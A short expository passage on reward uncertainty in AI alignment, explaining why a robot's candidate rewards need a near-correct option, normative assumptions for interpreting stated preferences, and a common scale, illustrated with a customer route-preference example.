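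Keeping the uncertainty helps only if the candidates include something close to the right reward and the robot can interpret the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that interpreting what people say they want requires normative assumptions. The candidates also need a common scale. If the designers divide both scores for the customer who wants quiet by ten, that customer's preferences stay the same, but the average now favours the fast route by 6.4 to 2.9. A customer who always makes the best choice would behave identically at either scale, so the designers can't learn the right scale from the customer's choices and have to set it themselves.
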